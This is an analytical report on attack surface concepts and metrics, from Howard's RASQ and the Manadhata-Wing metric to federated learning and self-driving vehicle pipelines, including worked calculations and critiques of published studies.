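# Attack surface analysis for machine learning systems and self-driving vehicles

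## What an attack surface is, and the two kinds of system it is applied to here

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out of it, or change how it behaves. Websites, operating systems and cars all have one. Security engineers list these points so that they can decide which to guard first. The idea developed around operating systems and servers in the early 2000s, and researchers have since applied it to machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples, and to self-driving vehicles.

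### Howard's idea

Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, established the phrase "attack surface" in software security. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) writes that product teams wanted to know how much more secure their next release was than the one on sale, and neither his group nor the academics he asked could answer. So he asked an easier question, which was how many features the product exposed to attack. He called this quantity "attackability" and distinguished it from vulnerability, pointing out that every bank attracts robbers but not every bank is easy to rob.

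Howard argues for shrinking the attack surface because nobody can predict the next flaw and many users never install patches, but an attacker cannot exploit a feature that is not running. His group reviewed old vulnerabilities and listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers had targeted, including open network sockets, services running by default and enabled guest accounts. He then weighted the items on the list and used them to score versions of Windows.

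Howard's *Attack Surface* describes a case from the following year that illustrates the point better than the scores do. An old encryption protocol called PCT had a flaw, and both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 contained the faulty code. Windows 2000 web servers with encryption enabled had the protocol switched on, so the fix was critical for them. Server 2003 had it switched off, so the flaw did not affect it by default. Howard also widened his definition of attack surface from a list of features to all the code, interfaces, services and protocols open to users, especially users who have not logged in. He advised engineers to run less code by default, let fewer strangers reach it, and give it fewer privileges so that a break-in does less damage.

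The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* in its security glossary as the points on the boundary of a system, component or environment where an attacker can try to get in, take data out or change what happens inside. This report uses the term in that sense and calls each of these points an entry point.

### Surface, vulnerability, vector, threat model

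A photography club's website might have a login page and a form where members upload pictures. Both are ordinary entry points. OWASP's *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, a draft guide from a web security foundation, lists login screens and file uploads among its examples.

Suppose the code behind the upload form contains a mistake that Howard, Pincus and Wing use as an example in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. The program should process any input of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer, but the programmer forgot to check the length, so the computer executes instructions hidden in a longer input. The missing check is a vulnerability, which Howard and colleagues define as a difference between what a system should do and what it actually does. An attacker who uploads a picture whose 600-character file name contains such instructions is using an attack vector, a route or technique for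 exploiting an entry point. Howard and colleagues use "attack vectors" to mean the 17 exposed features themselves, but IBM's *What is an attack vector?* uses the term only for the pathway or method, which is the meaning used here.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. NIST defines *threat modeling* more broadly and vaguely, as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, give a more workable definition with four parts: the attack surface, the actors, their capabilities and their goals. For the photography club, one threat model is a stranger with a browser who wants the members' addresses. Another is a member with a grudge who wants to delete someone's pictures.

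A vulnerability and an attack surface can change independently. If the programmer adds the length check, the vulnerability is gone but the surface stays the same size. If the club takes down the upload form instead, the surface shrinks, and the faulty code can stay on the disk without harming anyone. If the club moves the form behind the login page, the surface shrinks for strangers but not for members. The size of an attack surface therefore depends on the threat model, so Howard and colleagues compare two systems only when both face the same one.

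### Six meanings in the literature

Most works that use the phrase "attack surface" neither define it nor cite a definition. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 459 of them (71%) did neither. Another 86 cited a definition and 48 supplied their own. The reviewers judged the remaining 51 irrelevant after reading them, and excluding these raises the share with no definition to about 77%. Two reviewers classified the works independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the count is fairly reliable.

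They put 55% of the works in a "theoretical" class and take this as a sign that few people apply the concept to real systems. The figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the class also includes works whose level of detail they could not determine. Their searches ended in mid-2016, before most of the research on federated learning existed.

Theisen and colleagues drew six themes from the 19 definitions that at least one other work had cited. The table applies each theme to the photography club.

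| Theme | Definitions | What belongs to the surface | On the club's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 7 | The system's methods, data channels and data | The functions behind login and upload, the network connection, the stored pictures |
| Adversaries | 6 | The ways an attacker could do damage | Guessing passwords, sending the overlong file name |
| Flows | 2 | The paths that data and control take | The path from the form to the disk, for those allowed to use it |
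| Features | 2 | Exposed features, listed one by one | One open port, one web service, two forms |
| Barriers | 1 | The obstacles in an attacker's way | The firewall and the password check |
| Reachable Vulnerabilities | 1 | Flaws that a user can get at | The missing length check |

The choice of theme determines what an analyst counts, and sometimes whether a change looks like progress. When the programmer fixes the length check, the last row drops to zero, but the Features row does not change. Theisen and colleagues note that under the last row's theme, a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. When the club installs a second firewall, the Barriers row gets longer, which is an improvement under that theme. Two analysts can therefore publish attack surfaces of different lengths for the same system without either having missed anything.

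Official definitions also differ. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the attack surface as a set of ways to enter a system and cause damage. Its *Explore Terms* glossary credits the definition to Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, who later built a formal metric on it. NIST counts points instead. An upload form is one point, but it can be attacked in three ways: with an overlong file name, a picture containing malware, or a flood of uploads that fills the disk. The difference between the two counts is larger in machine learning and in cars, where a single camera or message format may be open to dozens of attack techniques.

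Theisen and colleagues treat Howard, Pincus and Wing's definition, which describes an attack surface by its targets, channels and access rights, as canonical, but they advise others to choose the theme that suits their field and cite it.

### One round of federated learning

Ordinary machine learning gathers examples in one place and trains a model there. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually changes the weights until the outputs on the examples are close to the right answers. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), all at Google, proposed leaving the examples where they are. They had phones in mind, because what people type could improve text entry on their phones, but this data is private and there is a lot of it. They called their approach federated learning.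 The participants that hold data are the clients, and the party that combines their work is the server, or aggregator.

Training proceeds in rounds. With federated averaging, the method McMahan and colleagues introduced, a round runs as follows.

1. The server selects some of the clients that are online. Call this set $S_t$ for round $t$.
2. The server sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$, along with settings such as the number of passes to make over the data.
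3. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own examples. It measures the error on a small batch $b$, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for batch after batch. In symbols, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error, $\nabla \ell$ its gradient and $\eta$ the size of the step.
4. The client returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and the number of examples it trained on, $n_k$. This is its update. The examples stay on the device.
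5. The server aggregates the updates into an average in which clients with more examples count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The result is the starting point for the next round, and rounds continue until the model stops improving.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one model weight. The server computes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the third client returns 5.0 instead, the average rises to 3.14. The formula does not limit how far one client can move the average. The server also never sees the examples, so it cannot check the counts, and a client that overstates $n_k$ gains influence over the average.

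McMahan and colleagues reduce traffic in step 3 by letting clients make many small adjustments between messages instead of reporting after each one. In tests with five model designs and four datasets, they needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronized stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure in which every client reports after each step. Abad and colleagues still call the communication overhead noticeable. It can still be noticeable with fewer rounds because each round moves a whole model out to every selected client and back.

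The security problem depends heavily on who the clients are. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or small connected gadgets. Abad and colleagues put their number at up to 10 billion, and only around 5% are available at any time. In the cross-silo setting, they are between 2 and 100 organisations with reliable machines, such as data centres. If ten hospitals have equally large datasets, one corrupt hospital supplies a tenth of the average in every round. One corrupt phone among ten million would supply a 500,000th of it if the server used every available phone, and would miss most rounds. An attacker in the cross-device setting therefore needs a great many corrupt phones or a very effective update.

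How the data are divided also differs. Phones hold the same kind of record about different people, which Abad and colleagues call horizontal partitioning. In vertical partitioning, organisations such as a bank and a retailer with shared customers hold different facts about the same people. This usually requires encryption and a trusted third party.

Howard's advice is a poor fit for federated learning. He told engineers to switch off features that most customers do not use and to require a login, reasoning that most attackers do not have one. A federated server cannot switch off client updates, because collecting them is the system's purpose, and a login does not help much when the attacker is an authorized participant. Abad and colleagues count clients and the aggregator as insiders. A client has access to the model, its weights, the training procedure and its own data, while the aggregator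 can inspect every client's weights. An outsider can only eavesdrop on traffic or query the model.

### From pixels to the brake

A self-driving car divides driving among a chain of modules called the driving stack. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes the usual arrangement, which ground robots and drones broadly share.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. A woman 40 metres ahead is walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second and is three metres from the car's lane. The car first collects data from its sensors. A camera records a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and the woman takes up a small patch of it. A lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, returns a few points from her coat. A radar does something similar with radio waves.

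Localisation works out where the car is. Satellite positioning alone is too coarse, so the software also matches sensor data against a high-definition map that records individual lanes. Without localisation, the software could not interpret a position such as "three metres from the lane".

Perception turns the numbers into objects. A neural network marks the patch of pixels and labels it a pedestrian, and a fusion step combines that label with the lidar points from the same direction to place her 40 metres away. Tracking then links this detection to those in earlier frames, which gives her speed and heading. Zhang and colleagues treat tracking as a separate module. It matters a lot for security because an object that appears in only one frame may never become a track.

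Prediction extends the track into the future. She will reach the lane in two seconds, and the car will reach her position in 2.9 seconds, when she will be more than a metre inside the lane. Planning already has a route to the destination and now sets the next few seconds of driving, which here means stopping five metres short of her. That takes a steady deceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared. Control converts the plan into brake and steering commands and keeps correcting them as the car responds.

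Any later module can amplify or remove an error that enters at the first. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who feeds false laser returns to a lidar. To trigger hard braking directly, the attacker would have to create a phantom vehicle less than five metres from the car, which is difficult against modern sensors. It is easier to create a phantom at medium range that appears to move. Tracking makes the phantom persistent, prediction extrapolates it into the car's path, and planning makes the car brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist. A list that names only the lidar therefore omits the later processing that determines whether an attack through it succeeds.

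Some developers train a single network to do the work of several modules. Zhang and colleagues exclude these end-to-end designs from their survey. The sensors in such cars are still entry points, but an analyst can no longer check what one module passes to the next.

Five things around the driving stack add to the car's attack surface. The in-vehicle network carries messages among the car's many small computers, including braking commands. An update service lets the manufacturer install new software by radio. Maps come from outside the car and need updating. V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", covers radio messages between the car and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. Cloud servers collect data from the fleet and may support the car remotely. Zhang and colleagues' survey of 121 papers excludes attacks over networks, so it covers only part of a car's attack surface.

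Howard's remedy is also hard to apply here, because the car needs its camera to drive, so the manufacturer cannot close it off as it could a network port. Anyone at the roadside can put something in front of that camera without an account, cable or password.

### What would show that a list helps

For both kinds of system, a list of entry points would help a defender if it named one they had overlooked or ranked them in an order that matches how attacks succeed. An unranked list of every entry point would help them little.

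Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and their quality varies. Tests of the formal metrics can show whether a larger measured surface goes with more vulnerabilities. In federated learning, researchers simulate malicious clients and measure how much the model degrades, which depends heavily on how many clients they assume the attacker controls. For cars, analyses of open-source driving software find flaws without proving that anyone could reach them, and some sensor experiments show that a detector can be fooled but don't test the effect on braking. Attacks on production vehicles are the most direct check on a list of entry points because they show which ones people used, although researchers with permission carried out many of these attacks. Evidence is scarcest on what defenders changed after receiving such a list.

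## Measuring an attack surface: the formal metrics and their tests

Howard's first measure of an attack surface, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ), was a weighted sum. He counted every instance of his 17 kinds of exposed feature in a running copy of Windows, multiplied each count by a weight and added up the results. Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing noticed that his list left out the technologies that run code embedded in web pages and emails, so the three added VBScript, JScript and ActiveX, bringing the list to 20. Several of the 20 are variants of one another, such as services and services that run by default, so the formula needs fewer rows.

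| What the score counts | Weight for each instance |
|---|---|
| Socket (a network address where a program listens) | 1.0 |
| RPC endpoint (lets another machine call a procedure on this one) | 0.9 |
| Named pipe (a channel between programs, seldom reachable from the internet) | 0.8 |
| Pipe or shared folder that accepts anonymous connections | 0.9 |
| Service | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it has administrator rights |
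| Web server handler or filter | 1.0 |
| Dynamic web page | 0.6 |
| Web folder from which programs can run | 1.0 |
| User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 for an administrator, plus 0.9 for a guest |
| File, registry key or shared folder that everybody fully controls | 0.7, 0.4 or 0.9 |
| VBScript, JScript or ActiveX, for each application that runs it | 1.0 |

A print service that starts automatically, has administrator rights and listens on one socket contributes 3.1. The service itself adds 0.4, its automatic start 0.8, its administrator rights 0.9 and the open socket 1.0. If the machine's owner gives the service an ordinary account, the contribution falls to 2.2. If the owner also stops it from starting automatically, the socket closes and only 0.4 remains.

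As a check, Howard and colleagues followed Microsoft's security checklists, which include disabling services, deleting accounts and tightening permissions, and then measured again. The score for Windows NT 4.0 with its web server, IIS, fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and the score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. The scores were certain to fall somewhat, because the checklists remove items that the score counts.

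The Code Red worm is a better test. Howard and colleagues report that it did not affect machines in the locked-down configurations but hit many Windows 2000 users who did not know they were running IIS. A locked-down NT machine, which scored 395.4, was therefore safe from the worm, while a default Windows 2000 machine, which scored 342.2, was vulnerable. The score moved in the right direction within each version of Windows, but it ranked these two machines in the wrong order for this attack.

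Howard and colleagues themselves warned against relying on the total. They write that adding sockets to accounts does not "type check" because the units differ. A machine with ten open sockets and no web folders that run programs gets the same score as a machine with ten such folders and no open sockets, although the two need different defences. The sum also ignores how features combine, so a socket opened by a service with administrator rights counts the same as one opened by a service with hardly any rights.

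A score also describes one configuration at one moment, and the owner of a low-scoring machine can raise its score by switching features back on. Howard and colleagues call it a big mistake to compare a Windows score with a Linux score, because the systems have different features and face different threats. They recommend comparing configurations of one system, one class of feature at a time. An engineer who finds an unexpectedly large number of administrator accounts can then revisit the design decision that produced them.

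### Entry points, channels and data

Howard chose his features from the history of attacks on Windows, so an analyst had to know that history before measuring anything. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) proposed starting from the code instead. Their metric builds on earlier work by Manadhata and Wing and sorts what an attacker can use into three sets.

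The first set consists of methods, the named blocks of code that take inputs and return results. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system, whether from a user or program that calls it, from stored data, or from another program that it calls. An indirect entry point receives such data from another method in the same system. On the photography club's website, the method that accepts an upload is a direct entry point, and the method it passes the file name to is an indirect one. Exit points are the methods that send data out, for example by writing to a log file. The set includes them because some attacks exploit what a program writes.

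The second set consists of channels, such as sockets, through which outsiders connect. The third consists of untrusted data items, which are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that the system shares with outsiders. An attacker can therefore alter a file and wait for the system to read it. The attack surface is the triple $\langle M, C, I \rangle$ of methods, channels and data items.

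Manadhata and colleagues reject a plain count of these items, because some are more useful to an attacker than others. They give each one a ratio of damage potential to effort. For a method, damage potential depends on its privilege, since an attacker who hijacks a method running as root, the all-powerful account on Unix systems, gains root's powers. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type. Effort depends in all three cases on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. The measure of the surface is three separate sums:

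$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} der_m(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} der_c(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} der_d(d) \right\rangle$$

Here $der$ is the damage potential-effort ratio. Keeping the sums separate avoids adding methods to files, but one system can then be better than another on one sum and worse on a different one.

To apply this to C programs, Manadhata and colleagues listed the library functions through which a program can receive or send data, such as *read* and *write*. Any method that calls one of them is a direct entry or exit point. They marked by hand where the code changes the program's privileges or checks a password, then used a tool to find which methods run before and after those places. They found channels and files by watching the programs run.

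The researchers acknowledge that their scores understate the true attack surface. They had no tool that could trace data from method to method, so they counted only some of the indirect entry points in two of the programs they measured and none in the other two. Watching a program run also reveals only the files it opens during that run.

### Two mail servers

Manadhata and colleagues first compared two open-source mail servers of similar size, Cyrus and Courier. All of Cyrus's methods run under a special account that can read every user's mail. The researchers gave this privilege a value of 4, between root at 5 and an ordinary user at 3. They scored an attacker's effort as 1 for access without a login, 3 for access with an ordinary login and 4 for administrator access.

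| Who can reach the method | Entry and exit points in Cyrus | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before logging in | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Logged-in users | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Administrators | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |
| Anonymous users | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
| Total | 147 | | 383.67 |

Manadhata and colleagues print 383.60, a trivial difference. Courier's score has a larger error. Courier has 56 root methods that anyone can reach, 31 root methods behind a login and 142 ordinary-user methods behind a login, which gives 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 473.67. Manadhata and colleagues print the same three terms but give their sum as 522.00. They also give Courier 239 entry and exit points in one place, although their table adds up to 229. Courier still has the larger method score after the sum is corrected, but the gap between the two servers shrinks from 138 points to 90.

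Of the other two sums, Courier's is lower for channels, at 2.25 against 3.25, because Cyrus opens an extra socket through which users edit their mail filters. Cyrus's is lower for data items, at 66.50 against 72.13. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the buyer, who should prefer Cyrus if worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine, and Courier if worried about open channels.

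The effort values describe an attacker who starts with no access. A value of 3 for a login makes sense only for an attacker who lacks one, although Manadhata and colleagues say that their metric assumes nothing about the attacker's abilities. A disgruntled employee with a mail account already has a login. If the value for an ordinary login drops to 1, Cyrus scores 477 and Courier 861, so the gap more than quadruples. The order stays the same, but a buyer who fears insiders has much more reason to avoid Courier than the published scores indicate.

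### When the weights decide the winner

Manadhata and colleagues chose the values 3, 4 and 5 from their knowledge of Unix security and call the choice subjective. To test how much the choice mattered, they varied the values for two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. They fixed the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access level at 1, and changed the size of the steps between levels. With a privilege step of 2, for instance, ProFTPD's special account gets 5 and root gets 7.

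| Privilege step | Access step | ProFTPD's method score | Wu-FTPD's method score | Larger surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 322.0 | 392.3 | Wu-FTPD |
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 | Wu-FTPD |
| 17 | 6 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 | ProFTPD |

The first row uses the values from the original comparison. Manadhata and colleagues print 312.99 for ProFTPD there, but the counts in their table give 322.00, and again the correction does not change the order. The order reverses in the last row, even though neither server's code changed between the second row and the third.

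The reversal comes from the method counts. Strangers can reach 27 root methods in ProFTPD and 29 that run under its special account. In Wu-FTPD they can reach 39 root methods and 55 that run with an ordinary user's privilege. Wu-FTPD exposes more methods in total, so its score is larger when the privilege values are close together. But each point added to the step raises root's value by two and the special account's by one, while the ordinary user's stays at 3. This adds 2 × 27 + 29 = 83 to ProFTPD's score and only 2 × 39 = 78 to Wu-FTPD's, so ProFTPD overtakes if the step is large enough. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose control of root than of an ordinary account, which can't be determined from the source code.

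Courier, by contrast, scored higher than Cyrus for nearly every combination of steps, because it has so many more entry and exit points. A plain count would give the same order for any two systems that differ greatly in size. The order depends on the weights mainly when the systems are close in size, and reasonable analysts can disagree about which weights to use.

Manadhata and colleagues advise users to choose a medium privilege step, so that privileges and access rights both influence the result. For the file-transfer servers, they put the medium range at 3 to 14, where the better-ranked server depends on the access values. Their own comparison uses a step of 1, which is below this range.

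### Testing the premises

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email to find out whether the metric's components made sense to practitioners. Fifteen worked at universities, four at companies and one at a government agency. Nineteen agreed that methods belong in an attack surface, 19 agreed about channels and 17 about data.

Support was weaker for the idea that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use something, with fourteen agreeing and four disagreeing. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol indicates the damage an attacker could do, and nine said the same about a data item's type. The dissenters argued that damage depends on the method that processes the data, however the data arrives. They considered a socket and an RPC endpoint equally attractive, whereas Howard had weighted them at 1.0 and 0.9.

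The administrators surveyed found the premises plausible, but they were judging a way of measuring, not the scores it produces. For stronger evidence, Manadhata and colleagues turned to 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Each bulletin describes one or more vulnerabilities and rates each as low, moderate, important or critical. Because some vulnerabilities had different ratings on different versions of Windows, the 110 bulletins yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item.

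They then used ordered logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes in ranked categories, to relate the ratings to the metric's components. A positive coefficient means that higher values go with more severe ratings. The coefficient was 0.948 for method privilege and −0.584 for the access rights needed to reach the method, both with p-values below 0.001. Flaws were therefore rated as more severe in privileged code and less severe when reaching them required a login. The coefficient for access rights was also negative for channels (−0.312) and data items (−0.310).

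The p-values make this result look stronger than it is. Microsoft based its ratings on how much harm a flaw could do and how hard it was to exploit, which are close to the metric's damage potential and effort. The correlation therefore shows that the metric's ingredients resemble Microsoft's criteria, but not that either predicts attacks. The bulletins also cover only features in which someone had found a flaw, so they cannot be used to test whether attackers target high-ratio features more than low-ratio ones. The whole weighting depends on that premise, and the only support for it comes from the 14 administrators.

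Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the steps of the method but not specific results, such as the ranking of the file-transfer servers. They support that ranking by pointing out that many of ProFTPD's developers had spent considerable time fixing Wu-FTPD and designed ProFTPD from scratch to be secure and configurable, which shows what the developers intended.

Their two worm cases are better evidence. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in an RPC interface that anyone could reach on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators on Windows Server 2003, and Sasser did not affect that system. A similar restriction kept the Zotob worm off Windows XP and Server 2003. In both cases the defenders had made an interface harder to reach without needing to know about its flaw. The worms support including access rights in the metric, but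 they provide little evidence about whether the sum of hundreds of such ratios means anything.

### Do vulnerabilities follow the surface?

A metric with imperfect weights could still be useful if systems with higher scores had more vulnerabilities, or if vulnerabilities clustered near the entry points. Researchers have studied this in several ways.

In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe designed a score for websites that a tester can compute from a browser, without the source code. It has 22 components, including file uploads, cookies, scripts from other sites and the number of internet domains involved. The overall score is the length of the vector these components form, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. They measured a small open-source community site at 14.63, two document-sharing products at 16.98 each and the music service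 last.fm at 35.74.

Squaring gives the largest component a lot of influence. Last.fm's cookies account for 625 of the 1,277 points under the square root, or 49%, mainly because the formula counts cookies from other sites three times as heavily as the site's own. Heumann and colleagues set such weights by their own estimate of relative importance and say that later versions should use empirically validated ones. They also include a component worth 10 points for missing or broken checks on input. A missing check is a vulnerability in the sense used here, so a programmer who fixes it lowers the score without closing any entry point. Any correlation between the score and vulnerabilities would therefore arise partly because the score already counts some of them.

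They tested whether large, complicated sites score higher and similar sites score alike, which checks whether the score measures size. They expect the smaller of two otherwise equal systems to be less vulnerable, but caution that this may not show up in practice, because code quality, security mechanisms and user behaviour also differ.

Another approach tries to locate flaws within a single program. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli, in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, describe a 2016 metric by Nuthan Munaiah and Andrew Meneely that uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Munaiah and Meneely measured how close each function is to an entry point, an exit point or a dangerous system call. They also used random walks through the graph to estimate risk. A function two calls away from the network would be more urgent to review than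 one twenty calls away.

Christopher Theisen and other researchers approximated the attack surface from crash records. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active at the time. Real use has reached these functions, so an analyst can approximate the surface without building a call graph. This method misses code that outsiders can reach but that has never crashed.

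A tester can use either method to decide which parts of a program to examine first, which is closer to what a defender needs than a total. But even a strong cluster of known flaws near the surface would need careful interpretation, because reviewers and attackers look hardest at code that handles outside input and will find more flaws there even if the flaws are evenly spread.

Moshtari and colleagues report that Manadhata and Wing showed in later work that their measure decreases when developers patch a vulnerability. That cannot be true of every patch, since adding a missing length check leaves the attack surface unchanged. A patch lowers the score only if it removes an entry or exit point, reduces a privilege or makes something harder to reach.

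Moshtari and colleagues write that earlier studies show applications with smaller attack surfaces to be less vulnerable, but this overstates the evidence in at least two of the works they cite. Howard and colleagues offered anecdotes about worms and thought it too early to draw conclusions about Windows Server 2003. Heumann and colleagues expected the link but said other factors could hide it.

### A model built from vulnerability reports

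Moshtari and colleagues focused more on listing what belongs to an attack surface than on scoring it. They read 810 reports from the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products, and 634 entries from the CWE list, which describes general types of weakness. They used grounded theory, in which researchers label passages of text, compare the labels and gradually group them into categories, instead of starting with a theory to test.

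They began with 500 randomly chosen CVE reports, 100 for each year from 2016 to 2020. They then drew 200 more, skipping kinds of flaw that no longer produced new labels, and added the CWE entries. They found the last 110 through keyword searches on categories that still looked incomplete. For each report they asked where the attacker got in (the entry point), what the attacker was after (the target) and what made the attack possible (the mechanism).

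One of the reports concerns OpenWrt, a system for internet routers. An attacker could send a message containing a very large number, which overran the memory reserved for it when the software converted the message into text. Moshtari and colleagues labelled the service request and the message data as entry points, the memory and the instruction that copies data into it as targets, and the conversion between data formats as the mechanism.

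The finished model contains 279 concepts, sorted by whether they concern source code, the running program, the operating system or the network. To see how many of these concepts were new, Moshtari and colleagues searched the literature and narrowed 2,150 papers to eight that discuss the attack surface of software in general. They report that these eight papers cover only 6.7% of the source-code concepts.

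The arithmetic is right for that level, where earlier work covers 8 of 119 concepts. Across the whole model it covers 25 of 279, or 9%. Coverage is highest, at 50%, for mechanisms at the network level, but there are only two of those, and earlier work mentions one.

The percentages are weaker evidence of gaps in earlier work than they appear to be. Moshtari and colleagues wrote the list of concepts used to measure that work, and they could lengthen it by dividing broad concepts into narrow ones. They also credit earlier work mainly with concepts that it names, whereas the Manadhata-Wing metric defines entry points by a rule that covers any method that receives outside data.

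Several supposedly new concepts fall under that rule. Moshtari and colleagues cite no earlier work for environment variables (settings a program inherits from its surroundings), command-line arguments, configuration files or writing to a log. They did not include the 2007 report on the metric in their comparison, but its list of input functions includes *getenv*, which reads environment variables, and *getopt*, which reads command-line arguments. Its examples of entry points include methods that read configuration files, and its examples of exit points include a method that writes a log file.

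A named list is still useful because a programmer who knows the rule may not think of a font file or a plug-in installer as a way in. Moshtari and colleagues found both in their material, and they suggest that testers use the model as a cheat sheet. But the model doesn't weight its 279 concepts, so testers with limited time can't use it to decide which to check first. It also mixes points on the boundary with flaws such as weak encryption and improper input validation, which belong in a separate list.

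### What a score can tell a developer

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing also tried the Manadhata-Wing metric in industry, on three successive versions of a component of NetWeaver, SAP's business software platform. All the component's code runs with the same privilege, so they based damage potential on where a method's data comes from. SAP's engineers had already listed possible attacks on the component and rated their severity. Attacks through a method's parameters averaged 5, attacks through stored data 3 and attacks through other systems 1. With a step of 8.5, the midpoint of the recommended range, these became values of 35, 18 and 1.

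A method with two parameters that also calls three methods of another system therefore has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. If every user of the platform can reach it, its effort is 1 and it contributes 73 points. If only other parts of the platform can reach it, its effort is 18 and it contributes about 4 points. The paper presents its approach as not requiring a security expert, but here the weights came from SAP's threat modelling.

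The component's score rose from 4,649 to 4,687 and then to 5,298 as SAP added features. In the third version SAP also made one public interface internal, which would have lowered the score if nothing else had changed. The metric is most useful for comparing versions of the same component in this way. A developer can see how much a proposed feature would raise the score, or how much making an interface internal would lower it, before anyone has found a flaw in either. The versions use the same weights and nearly the same code, which avoids most of the problems with comparing rival products.

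In the 2007 report, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues interpret a larger score to mean that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage. The score does not measure how many flaws the code contains, and they note that a system can have a large attack surface but few vulnerabilities. They also exclude attacks that do not involve sending data to the system or receiving data from it in the ordinary way, such as side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues like timing or power use.

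That makes one piece of advice from the SAP trial risky. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing suggest that developers test more when a system's score is high and can test less when it is low. Under the original mail-server weights, a single method that runs as root and is open to strangers adds only 5 points to a method score. Even if the total is low, an attacker can use a flaw in that method to take over the whole machine.

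## Lists of entry points for machine learning in general

The Manadhata-Wing metric treats methods that receive outside data as entry points, but it misses a lot in a program built around a learned model. A single method may receive every image the model classifies, so the metric counts one entry point however many kinds of image can fool the model. The training images also determine how the model behaves, but they may have entered months earlier through a different program on a different machine. Researchers who list entry points for machine learning therefore tend to trace data from its origin to the system's final action.

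### The route of a stop sign

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) treats the attack surface as a pipeline with four steps. The system collects input from sensors or stored data, converts it to digital form, runs the model on it and acts on the output. In one of its examples, a car's camera records a video image as the car approaches a stop sign, software extracts the pixels, the model labels them as a stop sign, and the car stops.

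An attacker can interfere at every step. Someone at the roadside can alter the stop sign. Someone who has broken into the car's software can alter the pixels after the camera has recorded them, replace the model, or change the label "stop sign" to "speed limit" before it reaches the brakes. Papernot and colleagues also count the collection and checking of training data as an attack surface. If an attacker adds enough pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits to the training set, the car may drive past an unaltered stop sign.

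An attacker who edits pixels controls exactly what the model receives, but needs access to the car's computer. Changing the sign requires no access to the car, but the change still has to fool the model after passing through the camera and any later processing. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin and other researchers printed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, and photographed the printouts. An object-recognition model still misclassified the photographs.

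Papernot's group also separates the attack surface from what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has some information about the model or its training data, while a black-box attacker has none and can only learn from the setting or from past inputs and outputs. In their second example, a network intrusion detector, they write that an insider who has the model and an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic face the same attack surface, but the insider is the stronger attacker. Howard would have counted a larger surface for the insider, because his approach depends on who can reach each part of the system.

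### Steps, components, stages and assets

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group, gives a much longer list. It divides a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It describes what could go wrong in each and suggests controls. It counts 78 risks, ten of which concern the system as a whole, but lists 79 because two of the inference risks share a number.

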